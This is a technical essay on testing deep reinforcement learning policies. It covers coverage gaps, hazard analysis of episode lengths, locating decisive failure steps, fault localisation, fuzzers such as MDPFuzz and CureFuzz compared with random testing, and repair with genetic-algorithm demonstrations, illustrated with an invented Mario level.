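A suite leaves out dangerous states and the policy reaches some of them, but it doesn't necessarily fail there. Neural networks don't memorise screens one by one, and pits look much alike, so a policy that clears the pits at steps 40, 90 and 150 may well clear the one at step 215. It has probably trained on that pit too, since the gap contains only states that the policy reaches, and the training data can include states that the tests omit.

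This is a reasonable expectation, but passing at the tested states doesn't guarantee it. Training adjusts the weights to fit the stored experiences, and many different sets of weights would produce the same actions in 31 tested states but different actions elsewhere. Practice at a state doesn't guarantee success there either, since the Mario agent whose runs kept ending at one untested place had presumably been there many times in training.

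Witty and colleagues tested how well deep Q-networks generalise in Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points by travelling along line segments for the first time. When they filled in a single segment before the game began, the agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten, although it had less left to do. This is only indirect evidence about coverage gaps, because the agent could never have met that starting position in normal play. The position is unreachable by the researchers' definition, so it lies outside any gap.

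Their other experiments used states that can occur in the game. The agent took over from human players, from other agents, or after 10 or 20 random actions of its own. The network overestimated the value of these states too, but by less than it did for the unreachable ones. In the agent's ordinary games, its estimates were close to correct. The errors therefore grew as the states became less like those the agent usually encountered.

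More varied training data greatly improved generalisation. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent when it took over from human players, and it did better in every other condition too. Longer training on the usual route slightly reduced generalisation. *Explore-Go* (2024) suggests that a policy that sees only the states along its best route may learn to rely on a coincidence, such as a background colour that happens to go with the right action. Training on more of the reachable states makes such coincidences less reliable, so the policy has to learn something more general.

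Networks do generalise, but how well depends on their training data, and a passed test suite gives no information about that data. Two policies with the same results may have been trained on very different data.

How well a pass predicts behaviour in neighbouring states also depends on how the failures are distributed. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined which starting configurations made agents fail and found two main patterns. Some failures form blocks of similar configurations, so a test anywhere in the block reveals the problem. Others are isolated points, so tests of the configurations around them all pass.

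Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an agent succeeded at a difficult task and failed at an easier one. A suite of boundary states consists entirely of difficult situations. A policy that handles them could still fail in the easier stretches in between, so those need to be tested separately.

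## Using episode length to find where a policy fails

Ordinary play reveals failures in coverage gaps that the tests miss. If most of a policy's episodes end in death after about the same number of steps, the policy probably has a problem at that point in the level. Tappler and colleagues used this pattern after their first round of retraining on the third level, when almost no tests failed but the rewards were low. They describe the failure's location only "as determined by episode length" and give no procedure, so the method below is a reconstruction.

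### Counting where episodes end

The tester runs the policy many times from the normal start, and records how long each episode lasted and how it ended. For every step t, the tester then calculates

h(t) = failures at step t / episodes still running at step t.

Statisticians call this ratio the hazard. Only deaths count as failures. An episode that reaches the goal or the time limit counts as running until then, but not afterwards.

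Take the invented level of 300 steps, where no test covers the pit at step 215. Suppose the tester runs 100 episodes, of which 12 fail at scattered points before step 212, 83 fail between steps 212 and 218, and 5 finish the level. Then 88 episodes arrive at step 212, and 83 of them (94 per cent) fail within seven steps. The failures might be distributed like this:

| Step | Still running | Failures | h(t) |
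|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 88 | 3 | 3% |
| 213 | 85 | 8 | 9% |
| 214 | 77 | 17 | 22% |
| 215 | 60 | 26 | 43% |
| 216 | 34 | 18 | 53% |
| 217 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 218 | 8 | 3 | 38% |

The values for single steps are noisy, especially the last ones, which are based on only a few episodes. It is safer to pool neighbouring steps and compare the result with the rest of the level. The 12 earlier failures are spread over 211 steps. At that rate, steps 212 to 218 would have had about 0.4 failures, but they had 83.

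Dividing the failures at each step by the number of episodes still running matters most when a level has several dangerous places. Suppose 60 of 100 episodes fail near step 90, 38 of the remaining 40 fail near step 215, and 2 finish the level. The policy gets past the first place 40 per cent of the time, but gets past the second in only 5 per cent of the episodes that reach it. A plain count of failures would make the first place look worse. The average episode length, about 142 steps, would be even more misleading because no episode ended there.

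### From a step to a place in the level

In Mario, the tester can take the median horizontal position at which the 83 episodes ended. If the policy advances 10 units per step, the failure point is at about x = 2,150. The tester can then find the same position in any other trace, however fast the agent moves.

The other option is to use the step number as an index into the demonstrations. Tappler and colleagues mention this kind of comparison as an alternative to using positions when the reference trace and the fuzz demonstrations have similar lengths. In a demonstration that also takes 300 steps, Mario should be near the pit at step 215. In one that takes 330 steps at a steady pace, he is still almost 200 units away at step 215 and reaches the pit at about step 237. Rescaling the index by 330/300 corrects this only if the demonstration is slower throughout, because if Mario lost the 30 steps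 at a single pipe, the rescaled index is wrong almost everywhere.

### When episode length misleads

The method works if all episodes start in the same state, the policy moves forward at a steady pace, and there is little randomness. Mario with two actions comes close to meeting these conditions as long as he doesn't get stuck.

If the policy instead waits 0 to 60 steps for an enemy to pass, its deaths at the pit are spread over steps 215 to 275 and the spike flattens. Varied starting positions have the same effect. In a gridworld, an agent may circle a room several times and then die a few cells from where it started, so the tester can infer almost nothing about where it died from the number of steps. In all these cases, the tester can group the deaths by position instead of by step.

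Two failure points can also produce a single spike in the hazard. Suppose that in half of the episodes the agent runs along a platform and falls into the pit at x = 2,150, while in the other half it takes a slower route on the ground and hits an enemy at x = 1,900. If both failures happen around step 215, they look like one problem in the hazard, but a plot of the final positions shows them separately.

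Episode length cannot show where a policy went wrong if the episode ends only when time runs out. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. All 262 failures in its data ended at the time limit of 220 steps. Episode length therefore separated failed from successful episodes perfectly, but the only spike in the hazard would be at step 220. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also distinguishes recognising that a run has failed from finding the step at which it went wrong. The same problem arises with a Mario agent that stands in front of a pipe until the countdown ends.

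For such runs, the tester can use the timing of successful runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) takes a stage that the failed attempt never reaches and looks for the step by which nine in ten successful attempts had reached it. If the robot lost its grip on the object before that step, the paper treats the last such loss as the start of the failure. In Mario, the tester could look for the step by which nine in ten successful episodes had passed the pipe. But a short pause doesn't mean the agent is stuck. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) diagnoses a stall only after sustained ineffective behaviour.

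### The crash and the decision that caused it

A sharp spike shows only where episodes end, and the mistake usually comes earlier. Suppose Mario's last chance to jump over the pit is at step 207. If he keeps running, he moves from a boundary state to a bad state, and the episode ends around step 215.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, proves that every failed run has exactly one step that makes the task unsolvable, provided that the task is solvable at the start, the number of steps is limited, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Let νₜ be 1 if the task can still be solved after step t and 0 if it can't. In a failed run, νₜ starts at 1 and ends at 0. It can't go back up, because if a solution exists after step t, then taking step t and following that solution would also have worked one step earlier. So νₜ drops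 exactly once, and a different action at that step would have kept the task solvable.

With a time limit, this step may come late. For example, an agent might have 100 steps, enter an endless loop at step 40 and always be 20 steps away from finishing. The task remains solvable until the agent wastes step 81. The paper therefore also considers defining the failure point as the step where the agent enters a loop it never leaves. This gives step 40, which is more useful to a tester who wants to know what went wrong.

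Other papers define the decisive step differently. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating language models, defines it as the earliest step at which correcting one action would have turned failure into success. If a slightly different jump at step 150 had changed Mario's timing so that he cleared the pit, step 150 would be decisive by this definition, even though he could still have saved himself at step 207. *ProTracer* (2026) uses the earliest deviation after which a robot never returns to a successful course, which depends only on what the robot did. For choosing new tests, the last chance to avoid the death is the most useful of these definitions because it is a boundary state.

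It is often hard to find this step by reading a record of the run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reruns software agents from successive points in a failed attempt and measures how often they succeed. In one attempt to fix a bug, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 reruns from step 5 and in none of 32 from step 6. The action at step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent had committed to a wrong explanation of the bug. The researchers also used four language models to judge where the attempt failed. Three chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and one chose step 49. On another failed run, two of the four found the exact step.

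### Restarting from earlier states

In Mario, the tester can replay a failed episode's actions up to some step before the death, then look for a way to survive with the same depth-first search that produced the reference trace. If the search fails, the tester goes back one step further and tries again. In the invented level, the search would find no way out from step 208 or later, but would find one at step 207 by jumping. The search takes little compute because only about seven steps are left before the death.

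Letting the policy itself continue tests whether it could still have recovered. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed robot runs from points saved every eight or ten steps. When they did this for 61 failures of one policy without adding randomness, no restart succeeded. A deterministic policy would be expected to fail this way because it repeats its mistake.

With small random disturbances to the arm's movements, 14 of that policy's 66 failures had at least one saved point from which the chance of success was, on a cautious estimate, 50 per cent or more. The median for the last such point was step 44 of 220. A fixed manoeuvre, in which the robot pauses, releases whatever it is holding and pulls back before the policy resumes, raised the number of recoverable failures to 33 and the median to step 64. The last recoverable point therefore depends on who or what takes over, and a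 search that may try any action can find a way out of states where the policy no longer has a realistic chance.

A tester can save time by restarting in the middle of the episode and then moving later or earlier depending on the result, halving the interval each time, but could miss the last point from which recovery is possible. This method works in a deterministic game with an exhaustive search because an unsolvable task never becomes solvable again. Measured success rates, however, can recover. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues re-examined 20 failures with more reruns, the success rate of the fixed manoeuvre rose again at later points in 8 of them.

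Choosing restart points well can greatly reduce the number of recovery attempts. *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had a motion-planning program take over from failed robot runs to collect corrections for training. The planner needed 7.62 attempts per successful recovery when it worked backwards through states saved every 50 steps, but only 1.79 when it used one saved state for each stage of the task and began with the most advanced stage. A successful recovery shows only that the task was still solvable from that saved state, so the tester still has to check the steps between that state and the crash to find the decisive one.

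The policy's own value estimates can also suggest where to restart. *CounterPlay* (2026) does this for simulated driving. Within a period before the failure, it takes the highest estimated value V_max and the value at the failure V_f, and sets a threshold between them:

V_thr = V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f), with ρ between 0 and 1.

It then restarts from the latest saved state whose value is at or above the threshold. With V_max = 2.0, V_f = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.1. A Mario agent trained by deep Q-learning already produces value estimates, since a state's value is the value of its best action. These would probably fall as Mario nears a pit that has killed him many times. Because they are only estimates, the tester should use them to choose where to look and rely on the restarts to find where the policy fails.

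In a random environment, there may be no single decisive step. In one of the runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the estimated chance of success had already fallen to 7 in 32 before the worst step reduced it to 1 in 32. The paper calls this gradual decline erosion, as opposed to a cliff. Even 32 failed reruns don't prove that success from a state is impossible, because the true success rate could still be up to about 9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

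### Ranking decisions by statistical fault localisation

With restarts, the tester examines one failed episode at a time, but many runs can be compared using statistical fault localisation, a method from software testing. In ordinary software, the tester records which lines of code each test executes. A line that runs in most failing tests and few passing ones is suspicious.

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to policies by treating the decision in each state like a line of code. The program plays many episodes and, in randomly chosen states, replaces the policy's action with a default action, such as repeating the previous one. It marks each episode as a pass or a fail based on a condition the user sets. Exact states rarely recur in games with images, so the program groups similar ones, for example by shrinking Atari screens to 18 by 14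 pixels.

For each group of states, the program counts the failing and passing episodes in which the policy chose its own action (a_ef and a_ep) and those in which the default replaced it (a_nf and a_np). One of the four formulas that the paper combines is the Ochiai score:

a_ef / √((a_ef + a_nf)(a_ef + a_ep)).

Suppose 100 episodes with such replacements reach the pit in the invented level, and the tester counts those that don't get past it as failures:

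| Place | Own action: failed / passed | Default action: failed / passed | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the pit | 66 / 4 | 12 / 18 | 0.89 |
| Flat ground at step 195 | 55 / 15 | 23 / 7 | 0.74 |

On the flat ground, the policy fails about equally often with its own action and with the default. At the edge, it fails 94 per cent of the time with its own action and 40 per cent with the default, so the edge gets the higher score.

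The default action has to differ from what the policy would do. If Mario is running towards the pit and the default is to repeat the previous action, he runs off the edge in either case and the method finds nothing. If there are only two possible actions, the tester could use the one the policy didn't choose. The method also works best with a balance of passing and failing episodes, which is hard to achieve if the policy almost always dies at the same place.

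Pouget and colleagues wanted to find out which decisions a policy's success depends on, not where it goes wrong. To check their ranking, they kept the policy's action in the highest-ranked states and used the default action everywhere else. In Pong, keeping the policy's action in 21 per cent of the states recovered 90 per cent of the original score, while a random ranking required 79 per cent of the states. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, however, the method never reached 90 per cent of the original score. They attribute this to the crude grouping of screens and to test runs that missed many states.

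Looking for faults only in the highest-ranked states may miss some of them. In their CartPole experiment, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a good policy and a poor one agreed on 80 per cent of the actions in the top 10 per cent of states. The two policies differed mostly in decisions that the method ranked as less important.

Later methods change what they rank or how they score it. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) ranks clusters of states together, which may suit Mario better, since clearing a pit can take several correct decisions in a row. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask, which trains a second network to recognise the steps at which random actions would leave the final reward unchanged, and treats the remaining steps as important. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) calculates the importance of each state from a model of the environment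 instead of estimating it from runs.

*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) applies the Ochiai formula to language-model agents. An agent may make a mistake and correct it later in a successful run, and a simple count then makes the mistake look harmless. The method therefore also checks the actions in successful runs for errors. A mistake could be hidden in the same way in Mario if the policy jumps too early but sometimes lands on a platform.

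Episode length reduces the work of this ranking, because the tester only has to rank the decisions shortly before the failure point instead of every decision in the level. The scores are correlations, so the highest-ranked decision may not have caused the failure. To check, the tester can restore the state before that decision, change only that action and let the policy continue, as *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) does with failed robot runs.

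## Searching for failures outside the suite

Episode length reveals a failure only if the policy's ordinary runs often end in that failure. If a policy enters a dangerous state in one episode in a thousand, a tester who watches 100 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. To find rare failures, the tester has to put the agent into situations it seldom reaches by itself.

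### Random changes to the policy's actions

The way to search for failures outside the suite that takes the least effort is to perturb the existing tests. Tappler and colleagues already do this by mixing random actions into their tests, and about a third of 40-step tests contain at least one such action.

Several specific changes in a row are much rarer. Suppose Mario can reach an untested ledge only by making three particular moves that the policy would not make. If the tester picks randomly between two actions in 1 per cent of steps, each of these moves has a probability of 0.005. The probability of making all three at the right moment is 0.005³, or 1.25 in 10 million, so the tester would need about 8 million runs on average to reach the ledge once.

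A higher rate of random actions would help, but it would also change what the test measures. At 10 per cent, the three moves would come up once in 8,000 runs. A 40-step test would then contain four random actions on average, and a death could result from them rather than from the policy. Random actions are therefore useful for finding dangers one mistake away from the tested path, but more distant ones call for a more directed search.

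### Counting covered states

A tester can direct the search by recording which states the tests have covered and aiming for the rest. When a state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, there are several ways to measure coverage. For state-boundary coverage, the tester records the lowest and highest value of each number during training and counts how many of these limits the tests exceed. For K-section coverage, the tester divides each number's range into K equal sections and counts those the tests have entered. State-action coverage also includes the policy's choice, so running and jumping in the same section count separately.

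Measured coverage depends on whether the tester counts sections for each number separately or in combination. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and 15 numbers describe the starting configuration. Dividing each number's range into 10 sections gives 150 sections, and a hundred evenly spread random tests would almost certainly enter all of them. But a fall may depend on several numbers at once, such as an obstacle of a certain height right after a dip, and the separate counts don't show which combinations were tested.

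Counting combinations gives 10¹⁵ cells. In a 12-hour experiment by Kang and colleagues, random testing ran 444,764 tests on BipedalWalker. Those tests can have entered at most one cell in about 2.2 billion. With so many cells, coverage is practically zero whatever the tester does. Almost every new test also enters a new cell, so coverage rises as much for a trivial variation on an old situation as for an important new one.

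Wider sections still leave too many combinations if there are enough numbers. Lin and colleagues describe the Humanoid robot's starting pose with 47 numbers. Dividing each number's range into just two sections would give 2⁴⁷ combinations, or about 140 trillion, so they did not try to map the shape of that robot's failures.

### How fuzzers vary the starting configuration

Fuzzers mutate starting configurations that already look likely to lead to failures, instead of working through a grid. This suits driving or walking, where the start varies in normal use. A Mario level always begins in the same place, so a tester would have to mutate saved states from the middle of the level or, as the Graz group does, sequences of actions.

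MDPFuzz (2022) starts with a pool of random configurations. It runs the policy from each one and again from a slightly altered copy. The absolute difference between the two total rewards is the configuration's sensitivity. It then repeatedly picks a configuration to mutate, with probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three configurations have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, it picks them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The rationale is that a configuration where small changes greatly affect the reward may be close to a failure.

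If the mutated configuration makes the agent fail, the program saves it as a result. Otherwise it adds the configuration to the pool if the agent earned less than it did from the original, or if the run went through unfamiliar states. To judge familiarity, MDPFuzz calculates

d = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ),

where p(sₜ) is high if earlier runs often came close to the state sₜ, and p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the same for a pair of successive states. It estimates both with Gaussian mixture models, which describe the earlier data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A low d means that the run was unusual.

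CureFuzz measures novelty with two neural networks. As He and colleagues explain, the first has fixed random weights, and the fuzzer trains the second to reproduce the first's output on every state it encounters. Both networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the second also matches the first well on states close to familiar ones. When the second network's error on a state is large, the fuzzer has probably not visited that state or similar ones before.

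SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping repetitive tests early. A network compares the states of a running test with those of earlier runs, and the program stops the test if they are too similar. Quality-diversity search groups configurations by how the agent behaved and looks for the worst result in each group. The fifth approach uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model first learns what normal configurations look like, and further training rewards it for generating ones that lead to unusual final states.

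### Whether coverage guidance finds more failures

MDPFuzz's developers reported that the familiarity measure helped it find more failures. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* by comparing MDPFuzz with a version that ignores familiarity and keeps a mutated configuration only if it lowers the reward.

They first ran the developers' code and found serious bugs in it. In Coop Navi, where several agents must spread out over landmarks without colliding, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the test ran, so the pool filled with final states, and mutating those tends to produce very short runs. In BipedalWalker, about 20 per cent of mutations changed nothing. After repairs, the simpler version found more failures than the full version in three of the four original tasks,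 all except driving in CARLA. In Coop Navi, the full version had found more failures only while some bugs remained.

That comparison gave both versions the same amount of time, which favours the version that spends less time on calculation. Mazouni and colleagues then wrote their own implementation, added three tasks and allowed each method 5,000 tests. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full version in all seven tasks. It found 33 per cent more in CARLA and, on average, 175 per cent more in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. In every task except CARLA, the full version spent more time calculating familiarity than running the policy.

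A poor choice of settings doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers tried 20 combinations of the number of clusters and the rate at which the models adapt, and none stood out. Changing the threshold for an unfamiliar run from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 also made little difference, because most values of d were close to zero or infinity. Values that extreme are hardly useful for ranking runs by how unusual they are, but they are plausible for a product of so many ratios. If every ratio in a 300-step run is 0.9, the product is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and if every ratio is 1.1, it is about 3 × 10¹².

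Both versions of fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft and failed from only about 0.5 per cent of starts. All three methods did about equally well on this task. Mazouni and colleagues had expected a tie only if the failures were evenly spread, but when they tested 4 million starting forces, they found that the failures were clearly clustered.

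The familiarity measure is supposed to increase the variety of failures as well as their number, but the study mainly counts them. Its plots of the failures show no clear difference between the methods in four tasks. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found a wide spread of failures, while both fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters. So the measure doesn't appear to have made the failures more varied, although two-dimensional plots of inputs with up to 406 dimensions are weak evidence.

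### Five fuzzers against random testing

Kang and colleagues compared all five approaches with random testing. They gave each method 12 hours per task on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times. For MDPFuzz, they used the version updated after the replication study. The tasks were BipedalWalker, CARLA and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill.

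The tested agents were deliberately chosen to be robust, and failed from only 1.1 per cent of random starts in MountainCar, 1.6 per cent in BipedalWalker and 7.2 per cent in CARLA. The second policy, used to confirm that each failure was avoidable, never failed in random tests of MountainCar or BipedalWalker. In CARLA it failed from 2.5 per cent of random starts, so the counts there probably omit some avoidable crashes.

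These are the average results for BipedalWalker, where a crash means that the robot falls within 300 steps:

| Method | Tests run | Distinct crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | Clusters of starts | Clusters of falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
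| Diffusion model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

MDPFuzz found 123 times as many crashes as SeqDivFuzz, mostly because it ran 48 times as many tests. It found only about 2.5 times as many crashes per test. Quality-diversity search found the most crashes per test but ran far fewer tests than MDPFuzz. If each test is expensive, as with a real robot, crashes per test (fourth column) matter more than total crashes (third column).

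Some fuzzers also didn't use the full 12 hours. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard configurations so readily that they ran out within eight hours on BipedalWalker and four on MountainCar. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run on BipedalWalker, the same as the number of configurations it started with. It may have dropped each configuration after its first crash, in which case the crash count reflects that rule more than the number of weaknesses in the policy.

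Random testing came second on BipedalWalker and MountainCar. On MountainCar, it found 5,731 crashes, about 2 per cent fewer than MDPFuzz's 5,861. Only one number in the car's start varied, so random sampling soon covers the range. Guidance helped more in CARLA, where the fuzzers vary 63 numbers. MDPFuzz found 291 crashes on average, quality-diversity search 195, the diffusion model 188 and random testing 157. But the standard deviation across runs was 55 per cent of the average for MDPFuzz and 68 per cent for quality-diversity search, so five runs are not enough to be confident about the order.

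Kang and colleagues attribute SeqDivFuzz's low count to its reliance on state coverage, which they say has only a limited connection with crashes. SeqDivFuzz found more crashes per 100 tests than random testing on MountainCar (1.21 against 0.91), but fewer on the other two tasks. Searching for new states evidently differs from searching for dangerous ones, and most unexplored states may be harmless.

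### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

The study counts two crashes as distinct if the runs start differently or follow different courses. A robot that stumbles over the same obstacle from two slightly different starting positions therefore adds two crashes to the total, so the 11,945 distinct crashes may come from a smaller number of faults.

To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped similar starts and similar runs into clusters. These clusters separate at least some causes of failure. In sample runs from one BipedalWalker cluster, the robot became unstable at low speed and fell forwards, while in sample runs from another, it lost its balance to the rear and fell backwards.

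In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the least variety. Its crashes formed only 2.0 clusters of behaviour, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for the diffusion model, probably because MDPFuzz keeps mutating configurations that are already close to a crash and so finds many versions of the same one. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between number and variety, but it hardly appears on BipedalWalker, where random testing and quality-diversity search did well on both measures and MDPFuzz was not far behind in variety.

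Varied starts don't guarantee varied failures either. SeqDivFuzz had the most clusters of starts on BipedalWalker, but its falls formed only 2.0 clusters. (Many of the figures are exactly 2.0, which is the smallest number of clusters that the researchers' measure of cluster quality can handle. Such a result may simply mean that the program found no clear groups.)

The different methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting configurations. Kang and colleagues conclude that each fuzzer has large blind spots, and recommend combining a fast one such as MDPFuzz with one designed for variety. The advice is sensible, but the low overlap is weaker evidence of blind spots than it seems, because two programs that randomly alter 15 continuous numbers will hardly ever produce the same starting configuration, even if both expose the same weakness.

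Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes found by different methods had a good deal in common. They trained a classifier on crashes from one method to recognise an approaching crash from the last 25 steps before it, then tested it on crashes from another. It was right in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with about 70 per cent for always predicting "no crash". The crashes may still have had different causes, because a robot that has lost its balance may fall in much the same way whatever made it stumble. It remains unclear how many separate faults the six methods found between them.

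### Using knowledge of the task

A fuzzer uses the results of its earlier tests to choose where to search next, but a tester often knows something useful before the first test, such as that a pole is harder to balance if it starts at an angle. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* builds this kind of knowledge into a method called Prior Random Testing.

For each number in the starting configuration, the tester specifies the value that makes the task hardest. The program then spreads its tests as evenly as possible, beginning near these values. It handles one number at a time and picks a value close to the point farthest from any earlier test. Suppose a number ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test uses a value close to 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that uses a value close to 0.5, which is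 0.2 away. Since this rule favours the edges of the range, the program shifts the edges to the hardest values if those lie elsewhere.

The same gap rule is useful for the invented Mario level, where tests start at steps 40, 90, 150 and 260 of a 300-step trace. Step 205, halfway between the last two, is the furthest from any existing start. If the trace runs along the ground there, a test from step 205 starts the policy two steps before its last chance to jump over the pit. The rule selects step 205 without any information about the pit, because that step is in the longest untested stretch.

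Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. Their agents were more robust than those in the Kang study and failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The averages over 20 repetitions were:

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
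| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Diffusion model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests in three of the four tasks, although on Humanoid its lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant. On Mountain Car, the diffusion model found a failure in only one of 20 attempts of up to 100,000 tests each.

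Except for the diffusion model, the other guided methods in the table follow the reward, and how well this works depends on the task. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward can't be used to identify runs that nearly failed. In Mountain Car, starts near the failures earn low rewards, which guide MDPFuzz directly to the failures. However, its 96 tests apparently don't include the 2,000 successful runs it needed as preparation. On Humanoid, the researchers had to switch off MDPFuzz's familiarity measure because analysing one test took about 553 seconds.

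MDPFuzz did worse than random testing on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but better on all three of Kang and colleagues' tasks. The two studies differed in their tasks and versions of the program, and also in what they measured. After finding one failure, a fuzzer can mutate it to find hundreds more nearby. This raises its total over 12 hours but doesn't help it find the first failure. The second table is therefore more informative about whether a nearly faultless policy has any weakness at all.

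Prior knowledge can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues assumed that Mountain Car would be hardest near the bottom of the valley, at a position of about −0.5, but the failures were around −0.3. This is one reason MDPFuzz needed fewer tests on Mountain Car.

The method's success also depends on whether the failures are clustered or isolated. Across agents trained with different algorithms, the researchers found that clusters tended to lie where the task was hardest. These clusters come from the task more than from the individual agent, so a tester can predict roughly where they will be. Isolated failures followed no such pattern, so the only way to look for them is to spread the tests evenly, which is inefficient.

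### Test suites for many policies

A fuzzer usually produces tests for one policy, so a developer who retrains the policy or compares several versions may have to generate new tests. Betten and colleagues instead select tests that are difficult for policies in general. They run 15 trained policies on every candidate test. A test's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if they all fail, since the test may then be impossible.

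The program sorts the candidate tests into a grid by how much the policies' runs differ from each other and how confident the policies are at the start, and keeps only the most difficult test in each cell. If it just kept the highest-scoring tests overall, many of them could be copies of the same problem.

The researchers tried this on small versions of four Atari games, counting a test as failed if the episode ended within ten steps. They took failures that MDPFuzz had found for a single policy and ran them with 20 other policies. In Breakout, only about 24 per cent of these runs failed, so most of the tests had exposed a weakness specific to the first policy. In Space Invaders, 88 per cent failed, but only 38 per cent of the tests could be passed by any of the 15 selection policies. The researchers suspect that many of the rest were impossible to pass.

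Selecting by difficulty across the 15 policies raised the failure rate among the other 20 by about 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. Each policy added to the selection helped less than the one before, while the work required grew in proportion to the number of policies. The grid increased variety in three of the four games. Without it, the tests for Asterix were so one-sided that a single policy accounted for 91 per cent of the passes.

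A suite of this kind allows a fair comparison between policies, as the Graz group's suites do, and it is not tied to one reference trace. But failures shared by many policies score higher in the selection, so a weakness that only one policy has, such as always misjudging a particular pit, can easily be left out. To find the failures of an individual policy, the tester still needs a search aimed at that policy.

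### A rival policy trained on the test data

None of these searches would catch a Mario agent that stays alive but stops in front of a pipe, unless the tester counts stopping as a failure. *Learning from the Test* looks for such cases with a second policy, called the challenger. The method records every run of the agent while CureFuzz searches for safety failures, then trains the challenger on these records alone. It then runs both policies from the same starting states and reports a case wherever the challenger earns a higher total reward.

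The challenger can outperform the policy whose runs it learned from because the records contain both good and bad attempts at similar situations. For example, it can combine the first half of one run with the second half of another. It only has to do better from some starting states to reveal a weakness. He and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks and reported an average of about 2,518 cases per task in two hours of searching.

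Most of these are not safety failures, and some may be trivial. In the experiments, any difference in reward counted as a case. On MountainCar, where the agent loses one point per step, getting up the hill one step sooner was enough. The average reward was −128.2 for the challengers and −129.8 for the original agent, so the typical difference was probably small. A tester interested in stuck agents could raise the method's setting for the minimum difference.

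The search also reported many similar cases. On MountainCar, the researchers divided the range of starting states into a grid, and the 3,752 reported starts fell into only 58 cells. On Acrobot, a task with a two-part pendulum, the method reported 5,450 cases in 467 cells, while MDPFuzz, using the same challenger, reported 3,869 cases in 93 cells. The method reported about 1.4 times as many cases as MDPFuzz and reached about 5 times as many cells, so the size of its advantage again depends on the measure.

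He and colleagues recommend the method only after thorough safety testing, because the challenger learns from the data that testing produces. If no safety test reached the pit at step 215, the challenger has no examples of how to cross it and may well fail there too. If both policies then earn the same reward, the comparison does not reveal the failure.

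## Retraining on fuzz demonstrations near the failure point

Fuzz demonstrations can supply the examples that test records lack, because the program that makes them doesn't use the tests or the policy. Every demonstration completes the level, so in the invented level they all get past the pit at step 215. Tappler and colleagues retrain the existing policy on the demonstration steps near a failure, which they call repair. They aim to correct the failure without disturbing the policy's other behaviour.

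### How a genetic algorithm makes the demonstrations

The program is a genetic algorithm that plays and scores each generation of action sequences, then favours the high-scoring ones as parents of the next. The whole population descends from a single sequence, the reference trace. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* describes the procedure and gives the settings used in the 2022 experiments.

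The program creates three in four new sequences by mutating one parent. It draws a number x between 1 and 15, then inserts x actions at a random place, removes x, replaces x, or appends x at the end. After each change, it stops with probability 0.2 and otherwise makes another. It makes five changes on average, which affect about 40 button presses in total.

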